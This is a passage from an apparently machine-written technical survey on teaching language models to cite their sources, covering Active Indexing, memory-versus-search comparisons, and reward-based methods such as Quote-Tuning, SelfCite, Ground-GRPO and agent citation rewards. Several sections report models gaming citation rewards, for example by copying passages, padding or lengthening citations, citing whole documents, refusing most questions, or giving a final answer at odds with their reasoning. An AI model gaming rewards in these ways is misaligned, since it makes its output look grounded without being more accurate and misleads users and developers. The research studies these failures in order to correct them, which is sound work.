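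Researchers who build search indexes into language models had already met part of this problem. *MixLoRA-DSI* (2025) explains that users' questions are shorter than documents and worded differently, so a model that learns identifiers from document text is poorly prepared for them. A common remedy is to train on generated questions instead of the documents. Huang and colleagues' method, Active Indexing, extends this idea to a model that also has to answer the question.

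### Training in both directions

Suppose the training collection contains a short article called *The Norrby Tide Mill Reopens*: "The tide mill at Norrby reopened in May 2024 after six years of repairs. The engineer Ilse Brandt replaced its oak wheel with a larch one, which lasts longer in salt water." Another document, *Choosing Timber for Sea Walls*, reports that larch posts on one coast outlasted oak posts by ten years. (Both documents are invented for this example.) Active Indexing keeps the originals and adds two kinds of generated text:

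| Direction | Generated question | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from title to fact | What did Ilse Brandt change at the mill, according to *The Norrby Tide Mill Reopens*? | She replaced the oak wheel with a larch one, because larch lasts longer in salt water. |
| Backward, from fact to title | Why might a builder prefer larch to oak in sea water, and does experience support the choice? | An engineer fitted a tide mill with a larch wheel because larch lasts longer in salt water (*The Norrby Tide Mill Reopens*). On one coast, larch posts outlasted oak posts by ten years (*Choosing Timber for Sea Walls*). |

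To make the forward data, a language model lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places, dates and concepts. For up to ten of them, it writes questions that name both the entity and the document's title, then answers them in detail from the document. The model being trained on this data therefore practises recalling a document's contents from its title.

The backward data starts from a passage. A search program finds related passages in other documents and groups two to four of them, each from a different document. A language model then writes an instruction that requires information from more than one passage, and an answer with a document title after every claim. The instruction must not mention the documents, because a user's question wouldn't either. Huang and colleagues discard about 5% of these examples because the titles in them are malformed or generic, such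 as "document 1".

Generating this much text with a large commercial model would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write a first batch, then trained small Qwen models on it to write the rest. This lowered the quality. In a separate run with Llama 3 8B on RepliQA, citation precision was 30.6% with backward data from GPT-4.1-mini and 25.3% with a larger quantity from the small model.

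Generated text can also contain errors. In one forward example from Huang and colleagues, the answer places the television series *Alias Smith and Jones*, which began in 1971, in the 1950s and cites a Wikipedia article about one of its directors. Training on that example would teach the model the false date and to cite that article for it.

Instruction tuning follows continual pretraining and uses 1,000 examples from each of five question-answering datasets. For the two tasks with short answers, this stage leaves out the documents behind the test questions. The model has already seen practice questions about those documents, though, because Active Indexing adds machine-written questions about every document to the pretraining data. Khalifa and colleagues had tested a harder case, in which the model had never practised answering questions about the test documents. The Active Indexing test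 shows whether a model can cite familiar documents in reply to new questions.

The final component operates when the model answers. Suppose the model has named larch as the wood in the Norrby wheel and is about to give a source. The software keeps all known titles in a prefix tree, a structure that branches wherever two titles diverge. At each step, it lets the model choose only among tokens that continue at least one title. If only one title begins with "The Norrby", the rest of the title is fixed after those words. This procedure makes invented titles impossible, but the model can still choose the wrong title. *Computed, not Memorized* (2026) describes the same procedure for search indexes.

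### Four tasks and their results

The benchmark that Huang and colleagues built, CitePretrainBench, combines four sets of questions with the documents that should answer them:

| Task | Questions | Documents | What counts as a correct citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Factual questions with long answers that draw on several articles | Wikipedia | The document entails the claim |
| ELI5 | Open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Web pages from the Common Crawl archive | The document entails the claim |
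| SciQAG | Questions about a single fact in a scientific paper | 22,743 papers from arXiv | The title matches the answer key |
| RepliQA | Questions about a single fact in a fictional document | The 7,182 new documents | The title matches the answer key |

Many web pages had no usable title or shared one with another page, so a language model wrote new titles until each was unique. The documents contain about 390 million tokens. Active Indexing adds 2.75 billion generated tokens, about seven times the original amount, of which 1.28 billion are forward data and 1.47 billion are backward data.

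For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its citation precision, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training before instruction tuning | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each stretch | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward data | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
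| Backward data | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Forward and backward data | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Most of the citations are still wrong. Active Indexing raises precision on SciQAG from 2.4% to 32.6%, but two in three citations still point to the wrong paper. On RepliQA, three in four are wrong. Larger models do somewhat better, but none of the five that Huang and colleagues trained, which had up to 14 billion parameters, scored above 41% on any task. The RepliQA scores are slightly too low because the answer key omits some documents that support the answer. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the citations of a model trained only on RepliQA, 7% of the model's answers cited a supporting document that wasn't the one in the key.

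The gain on ASQA is much smaller, from 24.1% to 30.9%, because the untrained model already did fairly well there. Its original pretraining had included Wikipedia, and the title of a Wikipedia article is usually the name of its subject. A model can cite "Richard III of England" for a claim about Richard III without any link between the claim and the article. In another preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly but had a citation precision of 59.6%, so it often named the right article even when it didn't give the right answer.

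GPT-4.1 did much better than the trained models at answering and worse at citing. On ASQA it scored 52.7% for its answers, against 27.6% for Qwen with Active Indexing, but its citation precision was 23.0%, and it fell to zero on ELI5 and SciQAG. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Huang and colleagues could not restrict GPT-4.1 to the list of titles, and it could not have known the titles that a language model had made up for the web pages. The scientific papers kept their real titles, so the zero on SciQAG is better evidence of poor citation. Even so, GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the later models that Topaz and colleagues tested recall real references far more often.

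Active Indexing also produced more accurate answers than appending titles did. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.9% on RepliQA and from 21.5% to 27.6% on ASQA, probably because the model was trained on each fact in several forms. Accuracy on SciQAG barely changed.

Huang and colleagues print several examples of wrong citations. Asked why online communities fall apart as they grow, one model gave a sensible answer about moderation and trust, then attributed much of it to a document about the far right in Canada. In another example, the model was asked about Boston's efforts to widen access to communications technology. It cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*, but the fact was in *Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives*. A reader who looked only at the cited document's title might well accept this second citation.

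### Why the generated data works

Active Indexing gives the model more text, more varied text and direct practice with titles, all at once. To separate the effects of these changes, Huang and colleagues trained models on RepliQA alone and increased the amount of training text in three ways.

Repeating the original documents with their titles brought no benefit, and sometimes lowered citation precision. Paraphrasing the documents and adding text that relates their facts to each other did better, but still worse than Active Indexing with the same amount of text, so variety explains only part of the gain. The model also needs examples that use a title in a question or give it as the source of an answer. With Active Indexing, precision was still rising when the generated text reached 16 times the size of the original, the largest amount tested.

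Backward data contributes the most, as expected, because it trains the model on the step that the test requires. Forward data alone works surprisingly well, with a precision of 23.6% on SciQAG, whereas Tay and colleagues scored 0% when they trained a model only from identifier to text. The forward examples may also give the model some practice in going from fact to title. Each document has a series of questions that all contain its title, so the title in the next question comes directly after the facts in the previous answer. The generated answers often repeat the title as well.

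In the same RepliQA experiments, the Active Indexing model ranked the right title first (Hits@1) 95.2% of the time when given the whole document. Given part of the document, it scored 72.8%, compared with 10.6% after extra passes over documents with appended titles. It scored 66.4% when given a question and the reference answer, and 54.2% when given the question and its own answer, compared with 7.8% for appended titles. Replacing the reference answer with the model's own lowered the score by about 12 points, so some wrong citations follow from wrong answers.

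These scores are higher than the 24.4% in the main results because the model had only RepliQA to learn, had far more generated text about each document, and chose from about 7,000 titles instead of more than 60,000. The right title was among the model's top ten for 88.4% of its own answers, which suggests that checking a shortlist against the documents could correct many of the errors. However, this would require access to the documents, and the method was meant to work without it.

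### Testing whether the model guesses from titles

A model could reach a respectable score by choosing whichever title sounds most like the question. Huang and colleagues measured how far this would get it on RepliQA. They joined each question to its answer, used a separate program to compare the meaning of the result with all 6,822 titles, and noted where the right title ranked. They then sorted the questions into four groups, from those whose title was easy to guess to those whose title was very hard to guess:

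| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the right title | 2 | 10 | 60 | 761 | 208 |
| Citation precision | 55.9% | 49.6% | 40.1% | 40.0% | 46.7% |

In more than 90% of cases, at least one wrong title was closer in meaning than the right one, so choosing the closest title would succeed less than 10% of the time, while the model succeeded 46.7% of the time. Its 40.0% precision in the hardest group is good evidence that it had learned links between documents and titles that can't be inferred from the titles' wording. The 16-point drop from the easiest group to the hardest suggests that it also uses the wording when it can.

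Guessing is often easier than the average rank of 208 suggests. The four groups are about the same size, and in the easier half of the questions the right title ranked around sixth on average. A model with a rough sense of the wording and some memory of the collection could do well on those questions.

Like the surname test on the biographies, this test doesn't show that the model used the specific fact. To detect a model that knows only each document's topic, the collection would need decoys, which are documents on the same topic that lack the fact. *DataDignity* (2026) provides such a collection, with 3,537 fabricated articles and matching "anti-documents" that resemble a source without supporting the answer. It is meant to test outside methods that rank possible sources for a finished response, but the same design would suit a model that cites its own sources.

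Huang and colleagues argue that a correct title also indicates where the model learned the fact, because their training presents each fact with the title of its source document. None of these tests measures whether the model learned the fact from that document.

### Memory, search and a mixture of the two

Huang and colleagues also compared internal citation with a conventional system that retrieves five documents and cites them. They varied search quality by mixing results from BM25, which matches words, with results from a stronger program that compares meanings.

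They built two hybrids. The joint hybrid is the Active Indexing model with further training on questions accompanied by retrieved documents. It first assesses whether the documents are sufficient, then answers from them, from memory or from both. The fallback hybrid begins with ordinary search and turns to the joint hybrid only if the system judges the documents insufficient. As an upper limit, they calculated the score of an imaginary system that always picks the better of the memory answer and the search answer. The share of correct answers on RepliQA was:

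| Search results | Memory only | Search only | Joint hybrid | Fallback hybrid | Always the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from BM25 (80%) | 31.9% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 32.9% | 41.8% |
| All from the stronger program | 31.9% | 62.2% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 70.5% |

Citation scores followed a similar pattern, with the memory model scoring higher than the search system only when search was poor. With the stronger search program, search alone answered almost twice as many questions as memory alone, and the better hybrid scored only 0.3 points higher than search alone. The search system was also at a disadvantage, because it had only three examples in its prompt while the memory model had been trained for the task.

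The hybrids could answer more questions correctly if they chose better between memory and search. With good search, memory was right and search wrong on 8.3% of questions. The fallback hybrid answered only 6.0% of those correctly, because it seldom rejected the documents it had found. The joint hybrid answered 51.8% of them correctly, but it got about a quarter of the questions wrong where only search was right. Memory is therefore most useful as a backup when search is poor or unavailable, at least until models can choose between the two more reliably.

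External citations have weaknesses that these accuracy figures don't show. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, models given real search results still fabricate 3% to 13% of web addresses. A fixed list of titles would prevent that in either kind of system. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines cases in which a model ignores the retrieved passages and answers from memory. In these cases, four models of 3 billion parameters or more still attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their claims, even though the passages stated something different.

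### What the training costs

The search system uses about 130 times as many input tokens per question as the model that answers from memory, because its prompt contains documents and examples. Active Indexing instead requires extra computing during training. The longest run for the 7-billion-parameter model took 320 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 hours for appended titles.

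By a rough calculation, training a model to cite from memory takes less computation than using search only after about ten million questions. The long training run processed about 9 billion tokens, and a token takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in a prompt. Search adds around 2,600 tokens to each query, assuming a 20-token question. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to generate 2.75 billion tokens of practice text, and it starts again whenever the documents change enough to require retraining. It also assumes that the two systems' answers are equally good, which is not true when the search program is strong.

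Training on a narrow collection also weakens the model's general ability. After continual pretraining on RepliQA alone, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.71 to 26.52. The citation training was not the main cause, since training on the same documents without titles raised perplexity to 32.15, and training on them with appended titles raised it to 54.31. The generated questions and answers apparently kept the model closer to ordinary prose. After further tuning for TriviaQA, nearly every version scored between 49% and 51% on that task, down from 56.0%.

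Including source information from the start of pretraining might avoid much of this damage. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that appending web addresses to documents during pretraining improved a model's performance on later tasks, but did not test whether the model could cite them.

### Larger collections, and documents that change

The closest later work is *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on about 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025, too recent for the original models to have known. It split each document into three-sentence fragments and attached the title to every fragment, which addresses the weakness that made Passive Indexing fail. When asked a question, the model writes a title and a fragment from memory before answering. This resembles the recitation method of Khalifa and colleagues, except that the source comes before the answer. Reinforcement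 learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, gives the model credit for a correct answer and for a title and fragment that match the right ones word for word.

The *RING* model with 8 billion parameters got 35.1% of its answers to English questions right. A search system that supplied one document reached 33.8%, and the best search system reached 39.5%. With 14 billion parameters, *RING* reached 41.2%, above the best search system's 38.3%. The smaller *RING* model began its output after 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the best search system. This difference overstates *RING*'s speed advantage, because *RING* outputs the recalled fragment, about 200 tokens long, before the answer.

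Xu and colleagues measured whether the answers were right, but not how often the model recalled the correct title, so the study can't be compared with CitePretrainBench on citation accuracy. They warn that the model may paraphrase or distort the fragment, and recommend checking it against an outside source when citations must be exact. *RING* shows that a model can store and use a large collection in this form, but not whether the titles it recalls are accurate enough to serve as citations.

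Some work uses similar generated data but doesn't aim to teach citation. *MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a small memory model on questions and answers that combine facts from several documents, and a larger model then consults it. *MeMo* omits document identifiers from this data so that the memory model can't use them as shortcuts. Generated questions can teach a model facts, but they will not by themselves teach it to cite.

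New documents are a problem for any model that stores its sources in its weights. Training on the new documents alone takes little compute, but *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval* (2026) describes how it typically makes a model worse at finding the old ones. When Xu and colleagues added news documents in steps, from 20,000 up to 100,000, the accuracy of a conventionally trained model fell from about 27% to 12%. *RING* stayed above 30% because it keeps the new knowledge in a separate set of weights. The choice of identifier also matters. *Replication and Exploration of Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora* (2025) found that models with numeric identifiers adapt badly to documents they haven't seen, because the numbers have no connection with the new content. Titles would have an advantage, but it would come from the same guessing that Huang and colleagues tried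 to rule out.

Deletion is harder because a document's facts would remain in the model's weights even after its title was removed. A search system can drop a document from its index at once. With Active Indexing, a developer could remove a title from the list of permitted titles just as quickly, and the model would never cite it again. But the model could still answer "larch" when asked about the Norrby mill, and the restricted decoding would then make it choose some other title, which probably wouldn't support the answer. *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (2024) trains search models to stop ranking a withdrawn document and to put a suitable substitute in its place. That is enough for a system that only returns documents, but a model that also answers questions would have to forget the document's facts as well as its title, or learn to give the answer without a source.

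## Rewarding models for quoting and citing

A developer can also reward the model for answers that a reader can trace to sources. The model writes several answers, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The pretraining text does not need document identifiers, because the model can copy a document's wording or cite a numbered passage in its prompt.

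Two kinds of training use such scores. In preference optimization, the developer pairs a better answer y₊ with a worse answer y₋ to the same prompt. The usual version, direct preference optimization (DPO), lowers

loss = −log σ( β [ log p(y₊)/p₀(y₊) − log p(y₋)/p₀(y₋) ] )

Here p is a probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the same probability under the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the probability of y₊ relative to y₋ increases from its value under the original model.

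In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training and receives a score, or reward, for each. Most of the work below uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one question and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely. A model can often raise its reward in ways the developer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. With citations, this could mean copying text or citing every available source.

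### Quotes that human raters prefer

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, was an early system of this kind. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to answer questions using Google Search results and to quote evidence for its answers. The quotes come from documents in the prompt, not from training data. While the model writes a quote, the software can restrict it to text from the retrieved page, which guarantees that the quote is verbatim.

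Human raters compared pairs of answers and judged whether each was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. Menick and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 33,000 of these comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and also to pick the best of many answers when the system was in use. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, on questions from Google users (Natural Questions) and from ELI5:

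| Training | How the system chose its answer | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | First answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning | First answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised only | Best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | Best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about ten points, but choosing among many answers helped more. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, over 90% of its remaining answers on Natural Questions were plausible and supported.

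The reward model received the selected quote but not the rest of the page, so a quote that was misleading out of context could score as well as a fair one. Menick and colleagues found misleading quotes, even from authoritative sources. GopherCite also did no better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a quote can support a false answer. GopherCite wrote each claim before the quote, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quote was the reason for the claim.

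### Quoting training data from memory

Human ratings are expensive, and a program can check a verbatim quote without them. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used this to train models to quote Wikipedia from their weights, with no document in the prompt. Their method, Quote-Tuning, measures how much of an answer x appears word for word in a trusted collection:

QUIP(x) = (25-character stretches of x that occur in the collection) / (all 25-character stretches of x)

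The stretches overlap, so a text of 100 characters has 76 of them. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether a string belongs to a set, makes the lookup fast.

For each of 20,000 training questions, the model writes several answers. Two answers can form a pair if their QUIP scores differ by more than a set amount and their lengths are similar. If several pairs qualify, Zhang, Marone and colleagues keep the one with the highest average score, so that even the rejected answer quotes a fair amount. If none qualifies, they drop the question. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer that quotes more. Since the model wrote both answers, the quotes in the preferred one already fit into a reply to the question.

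When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, Llama 2 7B originally named LeBron James, on the strength of four championships, and put Bill Russell behind him with five MVP awards. That answer had a QUIP score of 3.9%. After Quote-Tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, and the score was 60.6%. The averages for Llama 2 7B were:

| Task | QUIP, before → after | Overlap with the reference text | Perplexity of the answers |
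|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% → 54.5% | 22.4% → 24.2% | 4.96 → 3.78 |
| ELI5, not used in training | 26.8% → 41.4% | 18.8% → 18.3% | 3.93 → 3.55 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage (trained separately) | 25.7% → 59.2% | 21.8% → 23.1% | 9.03 → 5.39 |

Quoting rose substantially on all three tasks, and three newer models improved by 10 to 15 points on Natural Questions. The training also did better than generating 32 answers and keeping the one that quoted the most, which reached 50.4% on Natural Questions. Prompting the model to rely on Wikipedia barely helped (36.2%).

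The effect on answer quality is less clear. The reference answers in Natural Questions are Wikipedia paragraphs, so a model that quotes Wikipedia more will tend to overlap with them more, even if its answers are no better. On ELI5, where the reference answers come from Reddit, overlap fell slightly. TruthfulQA provides better evidence. The share of answers there that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

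A model can game the QUIP score because the score checks wording, not meaning. Wikipedia's article on the award states that Abdul-Jabbar "won the award a record six times" and that Michael Jordan won it five times. A model could join these passages into the false sentence "Michael Jordan won the award a record six times." Of the 24 stretches in this sentence, 15 appear in the article, so its QUIP score is 62.5%, slightly higher than the correct answer's score above. A model could also pad its answers with stock phrases, since "the United States of America" is long enough to count as a quote. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones.

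Quote-Tuning also doesn't name a source. The Bloom filter shows only that a string occurs somewhere in the collection, so a reader has to search separately for the article. A long verbatim passage written without any document in the prompt is good evidence that the model saw that wording in training, though perhaps on one of the many websites that copy Wikipedia. A 25-character match is much weaker evidence.

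### Removing the cited sentences

If a claim depends on a cited passage, removing the passage should make a model less likely to produce the claim. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a reward. The model's prompt contains a long document with numbered sentences, and after each statement the model writes the numbers of the sentences that support it. The citations therefore refer to the prompt, not to training data.

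Let C be the whole document, E the cited sentences and r the statement. Two quantities measure the citation:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely. The hold is close to zero or positive if the cited sentences alone keep it likely. When the two are added, the term for the whole document cancels:

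reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the invented article about the Norrby tide mill is in the prompt, extended to 40 sentences, and the model has written that the new wheel is larch. With the full article, the statement has a probability of 0.40. The table uses natural logarithms and invented probabilities:

| Cited | Probability with only the cited sentences | Probability without them | Reward |
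|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence about the wheel | 0.36 | 0.02 | 2.89 |
| The sentence about the reopening | 0.03 | 0.40 | −2.59 |
| All 40 sentences | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 |

For the correct citation, the drop is log(0.40/0.02) = 3.00 and the hold is log(0.36/0.40) = −0.11, which add up to 2.89. But citing the entire article scores higher, because the formula doesn't penalise unnecessary sentences. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations longer than 384 tokens, unless they are a single sentence.

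They used the reward in two ways. First, they had the model generate ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. Second, they trained the model to prefer the selected citations over the original ones, using pairs of responses with identical statements. They trained it with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, on only about 2,000 documents with questions.

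The experiments started with LongCite-8B, a Llama model already trained to cite. Its citation F1 was 73.8 on LongBench-Cite, a set of five tasks with long documents. Selecting among candidates raised this to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and combining the two raised it to 79.1. Training barely changed the accuracy of the answers (69.6 before and 69.8 after). Without LongCite's training data, which strong commercial models had helped to produce, the method improved a model from 65.7 to 71.5, below LongCite's starting score.

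The preference training was also easy to game, because the selected citations were slightly longer than the originals and the model could learn to write longer citations instead of better ones. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. Without this step, citation precision on one task fell from 82.3% to 62.9%, and citations grew from 106 to 153 tokens on average. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 caused a similar problem, with citations of 195 tokens.

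Unlike the rewards that check only support, this one tests whether the cited sentences caused the model's statement, although it considers only sentences in the prompt. In the benchmark, GPT-4o instead judges whether the cited text supports each statement. The two measures can give different results when the model already knows a fact. If a sentence in the prompt gives the Moon's diameter, removing it may hardly change the probability of "3,475 kilometres", so the correct citation would earn a reward close to zero. That would be reasonable for a test of cause, but it would give the model little help in finding the sentence that a reader needs.

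### Rewarding answers, citations and refusals

Rewarding a model for its citations doesn't ensure that its answers are correct, and some questions can't be answered from the documents provided. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes Ground-GRPO, a method that combines rewards for citing sources, answering correctly and handling questions the documents can't answer. The model cites numbered documents in its prompt, and a natural language inference model checks the citations.

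The first stage uses 300 questions that the documents can answer. Each statement earns points as follows:

| Statement | Answer | Citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an expected answer, with a supporting citation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contains an expected answer, with a wrong citation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Contains no expected answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model also earns points for using the required format. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward of up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable question. Attempting an answerable question earns an extra 0.5.

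Sim and colleagues measured the results with Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. Training raised it by 11.5 points on average for models that write a chain-of-thought first, and by 7.0 points for models that answer directly. With Qwen3-8B answering directly, citation F1 on ASQA rose from 74.7 to 88.0 and refusal F1 from 42.0 to 66.7. The method failed with Llama 3.1 8B answering directly, which refused nearly every question before training and answered every one afterwards, including those it should have refused.

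Models trained in two stages scored 6.8% higher on average than models trained with the second stage alone, mostly because of better refusals. Removing the penalty for wrong citations made the models attempt nearly every question. On QAMPARI, where only 29.5% of the questions could be answered from the documents, this lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal F1 from 68.0 to 22.8. The smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly better overall without the penalty, so the best settings for one model may not suit another.

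Training models to imitate GPT-4's answers often worked as well as reinforcement learning or better, though it used several times more data. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on ASQA with imitation and 68.8 with reinforcement learning, but on ELI5 it scored 43.0 with imitation and 54.7 with reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation helped with the long explanations in ELI5 but lowered scores on the short lists in QAMPARI. Sim and colleagues suspect that the strict reward led models to list only their one or two highest-confidence answers.

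The point system also lets a model surround a correct answer with unsupported claims without penalty, because a statement that contains no expected answer neither gains nor loses points, whatever it cites.

A model's reasoning could also contradict its final response. When asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model chose Josef Bican in its chain-of-thought, but then responded that it couldn't find an answer. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the decision to answer or refuse improved that agreement by 8%, but lowered Trust-Score by 1.2%.

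### When copying earns the reward

Rewards for support have a more basic weakness, which Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured directly. They used a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages in the prompt support. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass. If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, and the support rates are s_c for copied sentences and s_a for sentences in the model's own words, the reward is

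R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

For example, if the passages support 95% of copied sentences and 80% of those the model writes itself, the model can raise its reward from 80% to 95% by copying everything, without making its own sentences any more reliable.

This happened in training. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO and then tried two common remedies. One was a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the other a penalty for copying. On the ASQA test questions, the results were:

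| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Every version got a higher reward than the untrained model but gave fewer correct answers. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused most questions or wrote empty sentences that need no evidence, such as "The song was released."

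Authored-Sentence Credit gives a sentence credit only if it isn't mostly copied, the passages support it, and the question alone wouldn't be enough to support it. GRPO then compares individual sentences across the sampled answers, so a copied sentence is no longer rewarded for being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, among sentences the models wrote themselves, the share that was unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number that were supported rose by 46%. In a blind check of one Llama model, people found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

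The copying test checks for matching words, so a model can pass it by closely paraphrasing. After training, the models also refuse less often, even when the passages contain no answer. The support test uses all the passages together, so it doesn't teach a model which passage to cite.

Copying is a fault only if the user wanted a synthesis. Quote-Tuning deliberately rewards copying, and Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary support reward is enough for applications that need verbatim quotes. A quote is easier for a reader to check than a paraphrase, provided that the quote answers the question.

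### Search and research agents

In 2026 much of this work moved to agents, which run several searches, open web pages and write an answer with external citations. Developers often reward these agents only for a correct final answer, which an agent can reach by guessing or by checking only part of the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for supporting each step.

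Suppose a question asks for the engineer who replaced the wheel of a tide mill that reopened in 2024. A language model splits the question into two statements, that a certain mill reopened in 2024 and that a certain engineer replaced its wheel. The agent gets credit for a statement if it names the mill or person involved, the cited pages support the statement, and a chain of shared names connects the statement to the final answer. If O is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of statements that earn credit, divided by the highest share in the group, the reward is

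R = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × O × S

An agent gets no reward for a wrong answer, however well it cites its sources. It still gets a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer with no evidence.

After supervised training alone, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.5% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered the score to 18.9%, and adding the evidence reward raised it to 24.8%. The corresponding scores for a 4-billion-parameter model were 14.1%, 14.7% and 17.5%. These results show that rewarding evidence can make an agent better at searching, but they count only correct answers and don't measure how accurate its citations are.

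Because the judge reads all the cited pages together, an agent loses nothing by attaching the wrong page to a claim if another cited page supports it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer, because an agent could otherwise cite a huge number. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a more direct defence, in which a judge rewards an agent for citing all the documents needed to reach the answer and subtracts up to one point for irrelevant ones.

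Agents that cite images can also cite too much. In *MCite-RL* (2026), a model marks the region of a page image that supports its answer. Without a check on the final citation, it learned to mark overly large regions, which were more likely to contain the evidence. Compared with supervised training alone, the full reinforcement learning setup raised correct answers from 45.8% to 60.0% and the citation score from 18.7% to 36.1%.

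*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of an agent's citation reward on citation F1 and 40% on the citations' format, regardless of what they support. Its prompt for the judge also describes a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source snippet, which can encourage the copying that Pham and colleagues found.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent without using a judge of whether sources support claims. The agent reads a passage from a scientific paper with a citation removed, searches for the missing work and chooses one paper. It earns the reward only if it chooses the paper that the passage's author cited. It can't earn the reward by copying or by citing many papers, and it can't invent a paper because it must choose one that it has retrieved. Any other choice earns no reward, even if that paper supports the passage equally well.

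A separate citation reward may not always be necessary. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write research reports, using a list of criteria for each question that a language model updated during training. When reports began to gain citation precision by copying text, for example, the language model could add a criterion against copying. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on a benchmark of scientific reports, which includes citation quality, from 72.3 to 88.3. Shao and colleagues also split one training run into two, one with the separate citation reward and one without it, and the two versions performed about equally well.

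This agent learned to cite by imitating GPT-5 before reinforcement learning began, so the result may not hold for a model that starts without that ability. Training on changing criteria also requires a lot of computation, because a language model has to write and apply the criteria throughout. The final run took 27,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

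## Training small models on a teacher's cited reasoning

The research agent of Shao and colleagues learned to cite by imitating GPT-5. In rationale distillation, a small student model also learns to cite sources in its reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher. The method doesn't reward the student for citing or add document identifiers to its pretraining text.

The training objective only measures how closely the student's text matches the teacher's. A student could therefore learn to write plausible steps with citations in the usual places but still get its answer directly from the question. In that case, its citations would copy the teacher's style without showing where the answer came from.

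Another limitation of this work is that the citations in FARD and Pleias-RAG don't identify the documents a model learned from. FARD, a method for maths problems, trains student models to cite only facts in the question and their own earlier steps. Pleias-RAG, a pair of very small models, cites documents in the prompt.

### Students that ignore their own reasoning

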